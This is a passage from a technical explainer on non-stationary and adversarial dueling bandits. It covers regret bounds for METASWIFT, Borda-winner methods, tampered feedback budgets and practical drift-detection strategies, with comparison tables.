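The two matrices satisfy strong transitivity but not the triangle inequality, because the gap between arms 1 and 3 is 1/2, while the gaps through arm 2 add up to only 2ε. Suk and Agarwal also give a pair of matrices that satisfy the triangle inequality but not strong transitivity. In both, arm 1 loses to arms 2 and 3 by a gap of ε. Arm 2 always beats arm 3 in one matrix, and arm 3 always beats arm 2 in the other. Duels with arm 1 are slightly uneven, but if ε is far below 1/√T, the gap is too small to detect in T rounds.

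If both conditions hold in every round, a safe arm can no longer hide. For the winner w and any other arms b and c,

Δ(w,c) ≤ 2·Δ(w,b) + Δ(b,c).

If b ranks above c, this follows from the triangle inequality. If c ranks above b, strong transitivity makes both Δ(w,c) and Δ(c,b) at most Δ(w,b), which gives the same result. An arm b that stays close to the winner must therefore clearly beat any arm c that falls far behind. In the example, arm 2 would have to beat the worst arm almost every time. It would then win about 75% of its duels with arm 3 overall, which the learner would detect.

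Suk and Agarwal use this in an algorithm called METASWIFT. It duels a candidate against random active arms and replaces the candidate when another arm builds up a large lead over the sequence of past candidates. It does not rank the arms, because their order may change in every round. With L significant shifts, its dynamic regret is on the order of √(K·(L + 1)·T), up to logarithmic factors, and it does not need L as an input.

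When the preference matrix is fixed, the two-learner method by Saha and Gaillard already guarantees regret on the order of √(K·T), assuming only that a Condorcet winner exists. Adding these two conditions does not improve that worst-case rate.

Suk and Agarwal tested their method on ten arms, where each arm's Bradley-Terry score was half the previous arm's. Each run had 50,000 rounds, and each preference change shuffled the order of the arms. The table shows average dynamic regret over 50 runs.

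| Method | No changes | Four changes |
|---|---|---|
| METASWIFT | 3,048 | 3,346 |
| ANACONDA | 4,863 | 5,331 |
| Interleaved Filter | 140 | 14,142 |
| Random pairs | 18,688 | 18,684 |

Four changes were enough to make Interleaved Filter perform almost as badly as random choice. But when the preferences didn't change, METASWIFT, which is designed to handle changes, had about 22 times as much regret as Interleaved Filter.

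### A wider class with a different measure

The two conditions rule out many realistic matrices, so Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, use a weaker one. They assume only that, in every round, the winner beats each other arm at least as often as any other arm does. The losing arms may still form cycles. The arXiv matrix narrowly fails this test because ranker 4 loses more often to ranker 2 than to ranker 1.

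Every matrix with strong transitivity, including P⁺ and P⁻, meets the new condition, so significant shifts remain impossible to track. The 2024 paper instead counts approximate winner changes. A phase continues as long as some arm does nearly as well as the current winner against every opponent, with a tolerance of (K²/n)^(1/3) after n rounds. In the impossibility example, arm 2 fails this test because the winner always beats the worst arm, while arm 2 beats it only slightly more than half the time. Phases therefore last only about 75 rounds, and the problem correctly counts as hard under this measure.

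With A phases, regret is on the order of K^(2/3)·T^(2/3)·A^(1/3), and the user does not need to know A. The table lists the main guarantees without logarithmic factors.

| Method | Condition in every round | Needs the amount of change? | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEX3.S | Condorcet winner | Yes | √(S·K·T) |
| ANACONDA | Condorcet winner | No | K·√(S·T) |
| METASWIFT | Strong transitivity and triangle inequality | No | √(K·L·T) |
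| 2024 method | Winner is every arm's strongest opponent | No | K^(2/3)·T^(2/3)·A^(1/3) |

Either of the two methods with weaker conditions can have the better bound, depending on how many of the changes in winner matter. With ten arms, a million rounds and five changes that matter, ANACONDA's rate is about 22,000 and the 2024 method's is about 79,000. If the winner also changes by trivial margins in every round, ANACONDA's rate rises to ten million, while the 2024 method's can stay at 79,000.

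### Arbitrary preferences and the Borda winner

If preferences can change arbitrarily, there may be no Condorcet winner. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, instead measure regret against the arm with the highest total Borda score over the whole run. They prove that the best possible regret for K arms and T rounds is on the order of K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. For ten arms and a million rounds, that is about 21,500, compared with 3,200 for √(K·T).

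The lower bound holds even when preferences do not change. Suppose half of the arms are good and half are bad. Good arms tie with one another and beat bad arms with probability 0.9, except that one good arm does so with probability 0.9 + ε. The learner can identify this arm only by dueling good arms against bad ones, and each such duel adds about 0.2 to the regret. Finding the arm takes on the order of K/ε² duels, while settling for another good arm leads to regret of about εT. The regret from the two options is equal when ε is about (K/T)^(1/3), and is then on the order of K^(1/3)·T^(2/3). *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) reuses these preference matrices in a lower bound for tasks where the learner makes a sequence of decisions.

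The best rate is lower if one arm's average Borda score exceeds every other arm's by at least a fixed margin Δ throughout the run. A learner can then duel random pairs until it identifies that arm, with regret on the order of K/Δ², again up to logarithmic factors.

With Borda scores, a learner can also track changes without any condition on the preference matrices. Suk and Agarwal (2024) achieve dynamic Borda regret on the order of K^(1/3)·T^(2/3)·B^(1/3), where B counts significant changes of the Borda winner, and prove that this rate is optimal. The earlier example does not rule out this result. Arm 2's Borda score there is about 0.25 below the leader's in every round, so arm 2 is not a safe arm by this standard.

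A user who expects stable preferences but wants some protection against change can start with a method for fixed preferences. The Borda algorithm by Akash and colleagues does this and checks whether the results remain consistent with a fixed preference matrix. If they do not, it switches permanently to a method for arbitrary preferences.

### Tampered results

Someone who reverses duel results can make a stable matrix look as if it is changing. The learner should ignore tampering but adapt to a real change, and the results alone may not show which has happened.

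A common measure of tampering is a budget C, the number of results an attacker may reverse. Suppose one arm beats another by a gap of Δ. Reversing wins for the better arm in a share Δ of their duels makes the two look equal. A budget of C can hide the difference for C/Δ duels, each of which adds regret on the order of Δ, so total regret on the order of C is unavoidable. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) cites a proof of the same linear dependence for a related class of reward-based bandits. Saha and Gaillard's bound also grows linearly with C, so their algorithm's regret per round still approaches zero if the share of reversed results shrinks toward zero.

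A learner with low regret is easier to attack because it runs few informative duels. By round 10,000, Relative Upper Confidence Bound needs only about 117 duels between two arms to keep one ruled out if its win rate against the other is 0.3. Reversing about 23 of its losses would make the two arms look evenly matched.

Robustness can also increase regret when nobody tampers with the feedback. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) studies a method for continuous options with a setting α between 0 and 1/4. On some problems, its regret is on the order of T^(1−α) even without corruption, so it grows at least as fast as T^(3/4).

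*Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) considers reversed results together with late answers, when the learner does not know whether the delays are random or deliberate. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) considers preferences from several sources, each of which may deviate from the ideal preferences. Adding sources averages out random noise but does not remove the loss from their accumulated deviations.

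### Detecting drift in practice

The simplest check compares a pair's recent win rate with its older one. With 500 duels in each period, the difference has a standard error of about 0.03, so a change of 0.1 in a single pair deserves attention. Ten arms form 45 pairs, and about two of those will differ by more than two standard errors by chance.

This check needs new duels, but a learner that has committed to one arm produces none. A user can reserve a small share of rounds for duels between the favourite and a random rival. The check does not need duels among the rivals, because the favourite remains the Condorcet winner until some arm beats it.

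The right share depends on how much harm a late discovery would do. Suppose ranker 2 on arXiv starts to beat ranker 1 with probability 0.55, the reverse of the original result. Detecting this change at three standard errors takes about 450 recent duels between them.

| Share of rounds for checks | Cost of checks per million rounds | Rounds until detection | Loss before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
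| 1% | 360 | 225,000 | 11,250 |
| 10% | 3,600 | 22,500 | 1,125 |

If one such change is likely per million rounds, 10% is clearly the better choice. If the preferences are probably stable, 1% costs less.

The best response depends on the kind of change:

- If the date of a change is known, such as a redesign of the search page, the learner can simply restart on that date.
- For slow drift, it can use only recent duels. If a pair's win probability moves by 0.1 over 10,000 of its duels, a window of about 2,150 duels balances noise against outdated data. Each error is then about 0.011, so the learner cannot reliably settle much smaller gaps.
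- For sudden changes at unknown times, it can monitor the results and restart when they shift. Monitored Dueling Bandits, from *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, keeps a window of results for every pair and restarts when the two halves of a window differ too much. With ten arms and 10% of rounds for monitoring, each pair gets one such duel every 450 rounds. Filling half of a 200-duel window therefore takes 45,000 rounds.
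- Under weak regret, Beat the Winner Reset, from the same paper, is simpler. It works like Beat the Winner, but the number of wins needed for a match returns to its starting value whenever the incumbent loses. For a smallest winner's gap of 0.1, which the user has to supply, that number starts at 67 and is still only about 280 after the incumbent has won 100 matches in a row. A newly improved arm can therefore take over fairly quickly.

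Restarts and short windows make tampering easier because they discard old results that an attacker would otherwise have to outweigh. If tampering is a serious risk, a restart should require new duels from a source the attacker is unlikely to control.
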